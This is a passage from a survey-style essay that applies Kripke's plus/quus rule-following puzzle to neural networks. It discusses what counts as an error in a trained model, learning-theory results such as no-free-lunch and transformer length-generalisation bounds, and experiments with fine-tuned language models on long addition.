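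*How to Explain Miscomputation* (Tucker, 2018) distinguishes what a device computes from what it ought to compute. A device miscomputes when it computes something and in doing so violates a norm, so a calculator with a dead battery does not miscompute, because it isn't computing. For Tucker, what a device computes depends only on its own structure, which determines what it does and would do with every possible input. Its purpose is irrelevant, and he accepts that even the solar system may therefore compute something. Gualtiero Piccinini, whose theory Tucker criticises, holds that only things with a purpose compute. On Piccinini's view, a designer or user can give a device the purpose of computing a function only if the device, or a properly working device of its kind, can compute it. Kripke's argument bears on both theories because both depend on what a device would do under certain conditions,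 and those conditions have to be specified.

### What counts as an error in a trained network

Engineers wrote the software that multiplies and adds a trained network's parameters, and they know what that software should do. If a memory chip flips a digit, that is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. But nobody wrote the parameters to compute addition. A network that answers 5 to 68 + 57 may have carried out every internal operation exactly as the software specifies. It would then have correctly implemented F_θ, the function that its parameters define, even though it failed to add the two numbers.

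Addition is an unusually clear case because the trainer can say exactly what the right output is for every input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) recalls that Alan Turing proved that one of his programs matched the mathematical definition of the factorial. Nobody can do the same for a network that recognises cats or translates English into Hindi, because no one can define these tasks mathematically. Even with addition, there is still the question of what makes an output right for a particular network.

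The trainer is the nearest equivalent to Kripke's designer. The trainer's intention explains why everybody involved calls a wrong sum at 21 digits an error, even if the network never met a sum of that length in training. But it tells us little about the network itself. In the earlier example, two trainers want different functions but end up with identical networks. If intention sets the standard, the same output at 21 digits can be an error in one trainer's network and correct in the other's, although the networks are physically identical. Kripke likewise held that whether a machine malfunctions is relative to what its designer intended.

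Piccinini's condition is hard to apply here because it is unclear what the network's "kind" is. Some of Kuo and colleagues' training runs produced looped transformers that could add long numbers, and others did not. If the kind includes all networks with that design and training, some members can add long numbers, and a network that cannot is a defective adder. If it includes only exact copies of the failed network, no member can add long numbers. The trainer's wish then does not give the network the function of adding them, and its wrong sums mean that she failed to build an adder, not that an adder is malfunctioning.

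The developers of a general-purpose language model may have no specific intention about sums. They want the model's answers to be helpful and true, which covers 68 + 57 only indirectly. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay on design intention and derivative reference, argues that a chatbot's outputs can have meaning and truth-value even though its uses of names do not belong to the chains of communication by which people pass names on. On such a view, a chatbot's "125" can be true without the chatbot meaning anything by it, but its truth depends on people already meaning something definite.

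The training objective is written down and anyone can inspect it, but it covers too little to settle which rule a model follows. The loss does not distinguish the intended rule from one that differs only outside the training range, so by that measure 125 and 5 are equally good answers to a sum outside that range. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes a practical form of this problem, in which two networks can do equally well by their loss functions and have completely different weaknesses that are hard to see. Defining the objective over all possible inputs would require someone to say what the right outputs are beyond the examples, which brings back the trainer's intention.

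For language models, the objective can also give the wrong standard inside the training range. Developers first train these models to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. If most people who wrote about some sum got it wrong, a model can meet this objective by repeating their mistake. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them. The objective shaped the model, but it does not fully describe what the model does, and it does not seem to settle what the model ought to do.

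The remaining possible source of a standard is the model's users, who ask for sums, rely on the answers and complain when an answer is wrong. Their practice with "+" existed long before the model did. This standard applies even where the developers intended nothing in particular, and it can change while the parameters stay the same. For example, a user who asks for times on a twelve-hour clock wants 9 + 5 to be 2, while an accountant wants 14. Buechner's question about which users may stipulate the function therefore has no general answer, although the context usually shows what a given user is asking for. Like Kripke's community, users have only ever checked finitely many sums.

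The trainer's intention and the users' practice both give a usable standard for addition, and they usually agree. But using either standard means assessing the network from outside, as one might assess a thermometer, which does not show that the network itself follows a rule.

### Correction and the frozen benchmark

Barman and colleagues argue that language models do not learn to follow rules from text. Training on text applies the idea that a word's use fixes its meaning, but they hold that Kripke's argument shows no finite record of use determines how to use the word in new cases. They consider the reply that the training objective works like a disposition because it yields a probability for any new text. They answer that nothing justifies assuming that an unbounded range of new inputs will follow the same patterns as the training data. Another reply is that transformers can in principle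 carry out any computable procedure. This shows that someone could program a transformer to add, but not that a transformer can learn to follow new rules from examples.

They also consider Kripke's solution, on which an extension of a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. In their view, a community holds a speaker to a rule through ongoing correction, whereas a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, which they describe as a frozen record of past judgments.

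This is an accurate description of tests, but a pupil sitting an examination also faces a fixed list of questions, and nobody corrects her until it is over. The asymmetry appears because Barman and colleagues compare a speaker's whole life with one episode in a model's history. Over a longer period, people correct models often. In training, every wrong prediction leads to an adjustment of the parameters. Developers then train the model further on examples of good responses and on people's rankings of its answers, as Millière and Buckner describe. Once the model is in use, anyone who gets the answer 5 can object, and the model will often withdraw it.

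Models still differ from children in how long a correction lasts. A child who accepts a correction normally retains it. A model's parameters usually stay fixed while people talk to it, so an objection changes only the text the model is working from. A user who persuades a chatbot on Monday to stop answering 5 may get 5 again in a new conversation on Tuesday. The correction lasts only if developers use such conversations to train a later version. This difference gives no reason to think that models are outside the practice of correction altogether.

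Barman and colleagues also argue, independently of the benchmark, that even if the practice settles which answers are correct, it does not explain what ability produces them. They propose two abilities that should supplement experience. Abstraction replaces particular values with variables, and recursion applies a procedure again to its own results, so that it can continue without limit. Looking for these abilities in a model is reasonable, but finding them would not satisfy the sceptic. She has already reinterpreted column addition, which is a recursive procedure, and she can equally say that a variable ranges only over numbers below N.

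Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, accepts that developers correct models but holds that this is the wrong kind of correction. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a claim gets its meaning from its inferential role, which consists of what follows from it, what it excludes and what would justify it. People sustain these roles by holding each other to them. Someone who tells a child that her sum is wrong treats her as answerable for it, so she has to defend it or take it back. In Sambrotta's view, developers who train a model on ranked answers only calibrate it to statistical regularities, so it conforms to the patterns of inference without being bound by them. He regards its statements as simulated assertions and suggests calling them "degenerate speech acts", because no one in the exchange takes on the commitments that an assertion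 normally brings.

This argument contains two claims. The first is that a model trained on statistical regularities can acquire only statistical norms. That is close to the redescription fallacy, because how a system learned does not by itself show what it learned. A model might come to track what follows from what because doing so helps it predict text. The second claim is that chatbots lack the standing to be held responsible for their answers. An employer can demand an explanation from a bookkeeper who writes 5 and hold her responsible, whereas a complaint about a chatbot that writes 5 goes to the company that runs it. Sambrotta grants that chatbots give reasons, respond to challenges and retract statements, so the standing he thinks they lack is not a further kind of behaviour. This claim is harder to refute, but it has little to do with extrapolation, since being held responsible would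 not make a model better at adding 21-digit numbers.

### Use, self-correction and tacit knowledge

A less demanding view of meaning is kinder to chatbots. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use theory of meaning and generative AI*, apply the theory of Paul Horwich, who holds that a word gets its meaning from an idealised law describing the circumstances in which people accept sentences containing it. The law has no built-in "ought", and a speaker need not be able to state it. Janović and Babič distinguish three cases:

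- In explicit rule-following, a system knows that a certain rule is the right one and applies it.
- In implicit rule-following, it follows the rule without knowing that it does.
- In apparent rule-following, it merely behaves as if it followed the rule, as the Earth "follows" the law of gravity.

People mostly use words in the implicit way, and at first sight chatbots do too, because training has built the usual patterns of use into them. In later work, Horwich considered a further condition, that the follower sometimes corrects itself and acts against its first inclination. Janović and Babič find that chatbots do poorly on this condition, because they revise an answer only when someone explicitly prompts them to. In a note, they suggest one might say that a chatbot has corrected itself "in advance", during training. Even so, a child who learns a norm also learns to react to violations of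 it, while the model only becomes less likely to violate it.

The factual part of this no longer holds, because current models that write out their reasoning before they answer often recheck a calculation and change a step without being asked. Horwich also doubted whether self-correction was necessary. If his theory is right, the case for calling chatbots implicit rule-followers is therefore stronger than Janović and Babič allow. But Kripke's argument applies to Horwich's theory too. Real speakers depart from the idealised law because of interference such as distraction and haste, so to find the law one has to separate it from the interference. A speaker who says 5 may be obeying the law for plus with interference or the law for quus without any.

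All these positions start from what a model does and how people respond to it. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, think that no amount of success by these measures would be enough for mathematics. They argue, using a version of Kripke's problem about knowledge, that we cannot trust models to have settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians, however reliable the models become. They also point out that reliability does not make something a proof. The Miller–Rabin test can show that a large number is prime with less risk of error than an ordinary published proof, but mathematicians don't count the result as a proof.

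Their conclusion is strongest when people have to rely on a model's output without checking it. It is weaker when a proof-checking program verifies every step, because the proof then holds whatever concepts the model has. Likewise, a user who checks a chatbot's sum on a calculator does not need to know whether the chatbot adds or quadds. Tanswell and Berg do not think that checking closes the philosophical gap. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem mathematicians had in mind, but that is a question about what people mean and does not involve the model's concepts.

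When no such check is available, it would help to know what produces the answers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks for something between merely conforming to a rule and explicitly storing one. She begins with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit a rule about ears (pointed or floppy) and equally a rule about pupils (slitted or round), and she cites Kripke for this indeterminacy. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule the network's answers fit, but not what causes them.

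Her alternative is tacit knowledge, a notion she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal mechanism, a "causal common factor", is at work in all the cases the rule groups together. Suppose a network completes many sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". It may have memorised each sentence separately, or it may use one mechanism for them all. The outputs can be the same either way, but an experimenter can tell the difference by interfering with the network. Changing a common mechanism will change the answers to all the sentences, whereas changing one memorised link will affect only one.

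Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions, because he required inputs with a similar meaning to share an identical internal feature, and networks represent the same word slightly differently in different contexts. Budding relaxes this condition. Language models represent words with similar meanings close together, and she argues that this closeness is enough to send them through the same mechanism. As preliminary evidence, she cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower and its answers to related questions changed to match. She leaves aside whether "knowledge" is the right word.

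Applied to addition, the test would check whether one mechanism handles the carry in every column. If an experimenter disables it and the carries go wrong everywhere, the network is not looking up memorised sums. The test can also provide evidence about some inputs that nobody has tried. A network that computed quus by adding and then checking the size of the numbers would need a component for the check, and an experimenter might find it without entering a number above the limit. But a network can go wrong at 21 digits with no extra component, because its carry mechanism weakens with each column. Two engineers could agree about every detail of this mechanism and still disagree about whether the network is an adder with a defect or a device that computes a different function.

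## Theory: what finite examples and a learner's bias determine

Engineers who disagree about which function a network computes can still agree on what it will output for a sum longer than those it was trained on. Learning theorists ask how far the training examples and the learner's bias determine such outputs.

### No free lunch

The best-known negative results go by the name "no free lunch". Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short version. Let X be a finite set of inputs and Y a finite set of |Y| possible outputs. Suppose that every function from X to Y is equally likely to be the true one. A learner sees the true function's values on some of the inputs and guesses the rest. Whatever method it uses, its expected share of wrong guesses on the unseen inputs is

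(|Y| − 1) / |Y|

When all functions are equally likely, their values at different inputs are independent. After any amount of data, each of the |Y| possible outputs therefore still has probability 1/|Y| for an unseen input. If the output is a single decimal digit, every learner will be wrong on unseen inputs nine times in ten on average, no better than guessing at random. Lattimore and Hutter point out how strange this assumption is, since it makes a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies.

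*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains why trying several learning methods and keeping the best does not help. A scientist who keeps whichever method did best on examples set aside for testing does no better on average than one who chooses from the same methods and keeps whichever did worst. Each scientist's whole procedure is itself a learning method, so the theorem covers both.

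Kripke's sceptic also relies on the fact that finitely many examples fit many functions. But the theorem assumes that there is a definite function to learn, which the sceptic disputes in the speaker's case, and it concerns only how often a learner will get that function's values wrong. The sceptic also needs only one rival function rather than an average over all functions, and she can admit that this rival is far less probable than plus.

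The theorem is closer to Hume's doubt about induction. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) draws this parallel but disputes the sceptical conclusion that all learning methods equally lack justification. That conclusion depends on the view that a learning method takes in only data. Many standard methods also take in a model, which represents a bias, and we can reasonably demand only that they do as well as possible relative to that model.

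### The same sums with two priors

A small calculation shows how much the bias can matter. Let quus-T be the function that equals addition when both numbers are below T and gives 5 otherwise, so that Kripke's quus is quus-57. A learner considers plus and the functions quus-1 to quus-100, gives all 101 the same probability, and then sees every sum of two numbers below 57. Bayes's rule multiplies each function's prior probability by the probability of the data under that function, which here is 1 if the function fits and 0 if it doesn't. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Quus-56 drops out because it gives 5 for 56 + 56, and every function with a smaller T drops out in the same way. Plus and the 44 functions from quus-57 to quus-100 remain, so

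P(plus | data) = 1/45, or about 2 per cent

A different learner starts with probability 1/2 on plus and (1/2) · 2^(−T) on quus-T, for every T from 1 upwards without limit. The functions from quus-57 onwards have a total prior probability of (1/2) · 2^(−56), which gives

P(plus | data) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1/2) · 2^(−56)) = 1 / (1 + 2^(−56))

This falls short of certainty by about one part in 7 × 10¹⁶. Both learners saw the same 3,249 sums and differ only in their priors.

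The learner with equal weights gives plus a probability of only 1/45, or about 2 per cent, but it can still favour the correct answer to a sum. For 68 + 57, plus and the 32 functions from quus-69 to quus-100 all give 125, while the other 12 functions give 5. The learner therefore gives 125 a probability of 73 per cent. For 100 + 100, only plus gives 200, so the learner gives that answer a probability of 1/45.

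A prior cannot give every quus-T the same positive probability, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. In any prior that covers every T, the total probability of quus-T and all quus functions with a larger T shrinks towards 0 as T grows. So if plus is the true function and starts with some positive probability, a learner who sees all sums below higher and higher limits will become arbitrarily confident of plus. How soon this happens depends on the prior. A learner who starts with 99 per cent on quus-1,000,000, for example, will need to see some very large sums before becoming confident of plus.

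### Simplicity as a bias

A natural defence of the prior that favours plus is that plus is simpler. One formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A short program can print a million 1s, whereas a record of a million coin tosses usually needs a program about as long as the record. The Solomonoff prior gives shorter programs more weight, with a program of length ℓ contributing 2^(−ℓ) to the probability of its output. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner does better than chance under this prior, though they call the result extremely weak. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), almost all possible strings are close to incompressible, so a preference for short programs helps only if the problems people pose have more structure than most strings do.

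Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, because a fixed translator can turn programs in one language into programs in another. When the data are short, that constant can determine which rule has the shortest program. A sceptic can also choose the language after seeing the data and give it a one-symbol command for quus. Lewis hoped to solve this problem with naturalness.

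Even in an ordinary language, the simplest rule that fits the examples may be the wrong one. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that always chooses the simplest function that fits. The inputs are the sixteen binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the intended rule is to output the first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight strings, every output is 0, so it chooses "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. Someone who had seen tax bills only for incomes below the tax-free allowance would make the same mistake. If the learner instead sees a random selection from all sixteen strings, it will very likely find the intended rule. A rigorous version of the example needs a longer list, because with only sixteen strings the choice of language matters too much. In Kripke's example, a preference for simplicity leads to the intended function, plus, because plus happens to be simpler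 than quus.

Simplicity can even outweigh accuracy on the training data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain a result of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe about Bayesian learning with neural networks. After n examples, the probability of the parameters around a solution depends mainly on

n · (average loss) + λ · log n

where λ measures the solution's complexity and a lower total means a higher probability. Suppose that one solution handles every carry, while a simpler one ignores rare long carries, so that its average loss is 0.01 higher but its λ is 10 lower. After 1,000 examples, the simpler solution loses 10 points on accuracy and gains 69 on simplicity, so it is the more probable. After 10,000 it loses 100 and gains 92, and the solution that handles every carry overtakes it. These figures are only an illustration, and ordinary training does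 not necessarily find the most probable parameters. But if training does follow this pattern, a network could settle for a while on a method that its own training examples contradict.

### Learning in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a standard of success that needs no prior. A learner keeps receiving examples and states a hypothesis after each one. It learns a function in the limit if, after finitely many changes, it reaches a correct hypothesis and never abandons it. A learner can easily do this for plus and the quus functions if the sums arrive in order of size. It guesses plus until an answer is 5 where addition gives something else, then switches to the quus function that changes at that point, so it switches at most once. While it is still guessing plus, it cannot know whether it will have to switch later.

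Barman and colleagues discuss this as a possible answer to Kripke's sceptic and reject it. Their example is a learner that assumes a universal statement is true until it finds a counterexample. They argue that this method works only if the words in the statement keep the same meaning as the learner checks larger numbers, which is just what the sceptic disputes. If "plus" had meant quus all along, 68 + 57 = 125 would be the counterexample.

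The objection is correct, but it applies to every other theorem about learning too, since all of them take the target function as given. Learning theory can still help answer the questions of evidence and prediction.

Barman and colleagues also state, as a formal result, that a learner cannot learn such statements with a single switch if, after seeing the training range, it treats all cases outside that range as about equally probable. This condition is close to the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorem. Whether a real network meets the condition depends on its bias, and the kinds of network most studied by theorists favour some continuations over others.

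### Networks that continue in a straight line

Some networks take numbers as quantities rather than strings of digits. Many of these networks consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a two-layer ReLU network becomes linear along any fixed direction from the origin as the input moves far from the training data. At distance t from the origin, moving a further h in the same direction changes the output by approximately β · h, where β is a constant for that direction, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers infinitely wide networks that learn in infinitely small steps. In experiments, ordinary ReLU networks also became almost perfectly linear soon after the inputs left the training range.

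Such a network cannot extrapolate squaring. If it has learned x² up to x = 10 and continues at the curve's slope there, 20, it will output 300 instead of 400 for x = 20. Addition looks more promising because x + y is linear, so a network that continues in a straight line is biased towards plus and against quus. Xu and colleagues proved that, with enough data, these networks learn a linear function correctly for all inputs, provided that the training inputs lie in every direction from the origin. Pairs of positive numbers do not meet this condition, since they fill only a quarter of the plane. In the experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when the training inputs covered only some directions. Small errors in slope also matter when answers must match exactly, since a slope that is wrong by 0.1 per cent puts the answer off by 1 when the sum is 1,000.

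Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that the theorem covers only ReLU units. A GELU unit, a common smooth alternative, grows in a straight line on one side and flattens towards 0 on the other, yet the GELU network they measured diverged on both sides. They also argue that no fitted approximation extrapolates, and that a network gives correct answers outside its training range only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that produced the data. This seems too strong when the output is a symbol, because a network that writes the most probable of ten digits can be slightly wrong about all ten probabilities and still write the right digit.

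### Short programs for transformers

A language model receives 372 as text, so a number with more digits gives it more symbols to process. Language models are transformers, in which each layer updates every position in the text using attention, a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. After a fixed number of layers, the network outputs one symbol, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

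Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that transformers tend to extend a rule to longer inputs when a short program for it exists in RASP-L, a programming language based on what transformer layers can do. The language has no loops, because the number of layers is fixed. Programs can compare two positions or step from one to the next, but they cannot do arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input. The conjecture also requires that the training data be diverse enough to rule out any shorter RASP-L program that fits the examples and goes wrong elsewhere. It therefore describes a simplicity bias, with the transformer's own operations as the measure of simplicity. It predicts the following:

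| Task | Expected on longer inputs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Count from 2 to 5 | success | The next number depends only on the latest number and the end point |
| Copy a c d b (no repeats) | success | Find the current symbol in the original and write the one after it |
| Copy a b a b a (repeats) | failure | The same symbol has several successors, so the program must calculate positions |
| Add in the usual format | failure | The program must line up digits by position, and carries run from right to left while the answer starts on the left |
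| Add with labelled digits, ones first | success | Labels show which digits belong together, and each carry is available when needed |

In the last format, 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7, and the answer is b1a9. The tests by Zhou and colleagues agreed with all five predictions. However, success at counting means less than it may seem to, because every number from 0 to 155 had appeared as a symbol in the network's training, and only the length of the run was new. The network had learned to keep counting for longer, but it could not have learned what comes after 155.

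The conjecture does not imply that a successful network's parameters implement the RASP-L program. Transformers also may not find short programs easily. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random initial parameters mixes many computations chaotically, so a short program can exist without being easy for the network to learn.

What counts as simple also depends on the network's design. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives programs for addition and for copying with repeats that run the same RASP-L steps more times for longer inputs. A looped transformer can do this, but an ordinary transformer cannot because its number of layers is fixed. The same training sums can therefore lead the two designs to different continuations.

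### From a conjecture to a theorem

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for a related language, C-RASP, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. A C-RASP program counts how many positions so far meet some condition, then adds, subtracts and compares the counts. For example, it can check whether a string contains more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the totals.

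The theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length n, it considers transformers that can take up to n symbols and keeps those that match the target on every input of up to n/2 symbols. From these it picks one that nearly minimises a penalty on layers, precision, large parameters and attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program exists for the target, then from some n onwards the learner's choice is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols. The proof is a case of learning in the limit. The penalty leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms to consider, and each one either is correct at every length or is eliminated once the learner checks an input on which it fails.

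Huang and colleagues also proved that neither copying arbitrary strings nor adding n-digit numbers meets the theorem's condition. If a function meets the condition and its input is cut in half, the number of bits that must pass from the first half to the second grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of bits. But copying a thousand random digits takes about 3,300 bits, and copying two thousand takes twice as many. Addition is at least as hard, since adding 0 to a number copies it.

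To match addition at increasing lengths, the idealised learner must therefore pick transformers with ever more layers, higher precision or larger parameters. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) infers that ordinary training will probably fail on longer inputs, because a learner that prefers simple solutions will choose one that works only up to the training length. This is plausible, but Huang and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out success on such tasks.

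Later tests support the expectation. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports training transformers on formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), with strings of up to 200 symbols in training and up to 500 in testing. Accuracy stayed high for languages with a C-RASP program and fell with length for the others. The theorem still assumes a perfect fit on every short input, which no real training run achieves on a sizeable task. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a successor, C*-RASP, with a guarantee for similarly idealised learners whose vocabulary and input length may both grow.

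### How long the training examples must be

Huang and colleagues do not say what training length is enough. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated bounds for transformers with one or two layers by showing that a short string can stand in for a long one. Suppose that the output depends only on the proportions of different symbols. A string of a million symbols of which 30 per cent are 1s then gives the same output as a string of ten symbols with three 1s. If two networks of this kind agree on the short string, they must agree on the long one too. For one-layer transformers with finite precision, agreement up to a length of the following order is enough:

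max{ 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ² / ε² }

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, and L the size of the parameters. Δ is the period after which the position markers repeat, |Σ| the number of different symbols, τ the distance within which the network can tell positions apart by their distance, and ε the permitted error. Halving ε quadruples the second term. This method does not work for addition in the usual format, because every digit of a long sum can affect the answer and no short sum preserves them all.

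Limiting the average error also requires the inputs to be reasonably regular. Izzo and colleagues give the example of short strings that use one set of symbols and long strings that use another. The change can come at any length, so no amount of training on short strings will be enough.

There are only finitely many C-RASP programs with two or more layers of counting up to a given size. Some length must therefore exist such that any two of them that agree on all strings up to that length agree on every string. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no algorithm can compute this length, or even an upper bound on it, from the size of the programs.

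The proof uses equations in whole numbers. For any such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. If the smallest solution is enormous, the program rejects every string anyone is likely to try but accepts a much longer one. Like plus and quus, these two kinds of program agree on all the cases anyone is likely to try, but here no general method can determine how far one would have to search to find a difference, because Yuri Matiyasevich had shown that no algorithm can decide in general whether such equations have solutions. The two-layer bound of Izzo and colleagues does not conflict with this, because it covers a more restricted class of transformers, depends on measurements of the two networks and guarantees only approximate agreement.

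For transformers with fixed precision throughout, Yang and colleagues found a computable bound. It grows exponentially with the size of the program, and in the worst case nothing shorter is enough. Roughly, this is because a program needs only about log₂ T binary digits to store a number T, so a program of a few hundred symbols can change its behavior at length 2¹⁰⁰. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also proves that two fixed-precision transformers agree on all inputs if they agree exactly on inputs up to a certain length.

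If a trainer knows a transformer's size and precision, finitely many examples can in principle determine what it computes at every length. This works only because the trainer has ruled out every function that such a transformer cannot compute. In the usual format, these include addition over all lengths.

### Why a limit alone proves little

A network that uses the right method can still fail on long strings because its numbers have finite precision. Suppose a network compares the share of a's in a string with the share of b's, and the string has one more a than b. In a string of n symbols, the shares differ by 1/n. If the network rounds everything below 2^(−10) to zero, it will miss the difference once n exceeds 1,024. Every actual language model also has a context window, the largest number of symbols it can process at once. Zhou and colleagues expected some decline with length even on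 the tasks where their conjecture predicts success. Since every network fails at some length, as every person does, a length limit alone cannot show that a network learned the wrong rule.

Barman and colleagues propose examining how performance declines. They expect a system that has learned a rule to get gradually worse as it runs short of memory or precision, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that it has not learned the rule. This is useful evidence, but neither pattern is conclusive. A computer's adding circuit may be exact up to 2,147,483,647 and wrong immediately afterwards because it has run out of binary digits. And a network that never had a method that works at every length may decline gradually as its carry mechanism weakens. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums test both whether a model can represent longer numerals and whether it can apply the procedure to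 them, and that their measurements do not fully separate the two.

Changing the task while keeping the length fixed can help separate such causes. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained transformers to copy ten symbols after a delay of 15 to 25 positions, within a window of 256. They then changed the delay but not the window. Accuracy fell at unfamiliar delays even though the networks had used all those positions in training, so window size cannot explain the failure. Networks without explicit position markers generalized best.

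## Experiments with networks trained on addition and counting up to a limit

The standard experiment on length generalisation trains a network on sums of up to n digits, tests it on sums of n + 1 digits or more, and scores each answer by exact match. Addition suits this because the experimenter can generate any number of examples, knows the right answer to each, and can keep every longer sum out of the training data. The test has to go beyond the training range because tests within it can be very easy. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) held back a random fifth of all sums of two-digit numbers. A simple table of single-column steps, compiled from the other four fifths, gave the right answer to every held-out sum.

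Training examples may cover a range unevenly, so the largest number of digits does not fully describe it. If a trainer draws numbers at random from everything below 10⁶⁰, nine in ten will have 60 digits. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) describes a network that learned from such sums and answered all new sums of the same kind correctly. On a test that gave short and long numbers equal weight, it scored 1.4 per cent, about what a network would score if it could add only 60-digit numbers. It failed on shorter numbers, of which it had seen few or none in training.

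### Language models fine-tuned on sums

Barman and colleagues started from language models that developers had already trained on large amounts of text. They then fine-tuned these models, which means training them further, on sums alone. Their results, averaged over three runs each, include the following:

| Model | Longest numbers in fine-tuning | Aid | Within range | 1–2 digits beyond | 3–4 digits beyond |
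|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | none | 30.18% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | column decoder | 99.50% | 58.34% | 1.36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | none | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | number features | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | none | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | number features | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
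| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | position markers | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | none | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | number features | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

Unaided Llama-3.2-1B shows the clearest collapse. It correctly answered most sums within its training range, one in a thousand just beyond it and none further out. The zero scores for unaided GPT-2 and Qwen3 are weaker evidence of collapse, because these models were often wrong within the range too. The range also covers only the sums used in fine-tuning, and the pretraining text probably contained some longer ones.

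*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes failures of this kind as a "precipitous drop from near-perfection to random guessing". But exact-match scoring can make a decline look steeper than it is. A network that gets 90 per cent of digits right, with independent errors, will get only 8 per cent of 24-digit answers entirely right, even though random guessing would get only 10 per cent of digits right. A score near zero could therefore mean either that the network has lost the method altogether or that it makes a few mistakes in every answer.

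Barman and colleagues also looked for the last digit of the sum inside Llama-3.2-1B. They used a linear probe, a simple readout trained to recover information from a network's internal numbers. Just before the network answered, the probe recovered the last digit of the first number 87.0 per cent of the time and that of the second 98.1 per cent of the time. It recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7 per cent of the time, barely above the chance rate of 10 per cent. In the version with number features, this rose to 84.8 per cent, yet that version still answered only one in a thousand of the longest sums correctly. Barman and colleagues conclude that a good internal representation of numbers is not enough for stable extrapolation.

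That conclusion is reasonable, but the probe supports it only indirectly. The researchers ran the probe on numbers from 0 to 999, so it gives no information about the network's internal state during a 19-digit sum, when the representation may itself have broken down. The 12.7 per cent means only that the probe failed to find the last digit at one point in the computation and in one form. The unaided network must still have worked out that digit, because it correctly answered 94.44 per cent of sums within its range.

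### Remedies and how far they reach

The simplest remedy is to write the answer with its ones digit first, so that the network has each carry before it computes the next digit. This speeds up learning but does little for longer sums. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, found that small transformers took about 7.4 times as long to learn three-digit addition when the answer was in the usual order. With either order, the networks were almost perfect within the training range and never right beyond it.

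Position markers address a different difficulty, which is matching digits from the same column. To add 372 and 158, a transformer has to combine the 7 and the 5, which are four places apart in "372+158". In "4372+9158" they are five places apart, and the distance keeps growing with the length of the numbers. Longer sums will therefore contain distances that are unfamiliar to a network that has learned to pair digits by distance. Abacus-style markers label each digit with its column, so both tens digits get the same label wherever they stand. If the longest training numbers have 20 digits, the label for column 21 gets no training, but a trainer can solve this by starting the numbering at a random point in each example. Although the markers contain no information about carrying, in the experiments of Barman and colleagues they raised Qwen3's score from 0 to 34.20 per cent at three or four digits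 beyond the training range.

Their other two aids also supply structure that ordinary text lacks. The column decoder replaces each number in the prompt with a single vector, and a separate component with direct access to the matching digits then writes the answer. The number features are extra inputs computed from each number's value, and the accompanying training rewards internal states that represent things such as the carry.

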